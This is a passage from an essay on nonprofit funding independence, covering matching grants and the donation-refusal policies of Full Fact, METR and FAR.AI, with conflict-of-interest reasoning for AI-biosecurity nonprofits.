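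Donors can also design their grants to discourage crowding out. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations, which would give them a reason to keep fundraising. Philanthropists can similarly match a nonprofit's new income. Sentinel's grant to the DNA sequence consortium matches the fees its members pay, so each new paying member also brings in money from Sentinel. A donor could also match a nonprofit's first government contract. This would reward the nonprofit for finding a new client, and the matching money could pay for the overhead and advocacy that the contract doesn't cover.

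### Nonprofits that refuse some kinds of money

Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims by politicians and the media, refuses charitable donations from government. Its *Donation refusal policy* commits it to complete editorial independence and to staying non-partisan, with no ties to any party or government. The charity seeks diverse funders and publishes the names of those that give more than £25,000 a year. It also refuses gifts if the donor demands rights to its intellectual property and the trustees find this unacceptable. Government contracts often demand such rights.

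METR, an American nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control, gets its income mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It lists UK AISI among its supporters. It does not take money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it depends on the companies to some extent because it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

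FAR.AI, which leads the Commission's biological lot, also does government work but does not want to depend on government money. In *We are committed to transparency*, it tells donors that it relies on philanthropy to stay independent and to work on areas that commercial developers neglect. This is an appeal for donations, so FAR.AI has an interest in saying so.

Full Fact, which checks ministers' claims, and METR, which assesses AI companies' models, both avoid money from those they judge. An AI-biosecurity nonprofit that only tests models can, like METR, sell its work to governments. One that also criticises government policy on DNA screening or pandemic preparedness would have a conflict of interest in taking money from either governments or AI companies. If it refused both, it would depend entirely on philanthropy, and in the example it would give up the $1.09 million a year that lets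 it survive losing its main funder.
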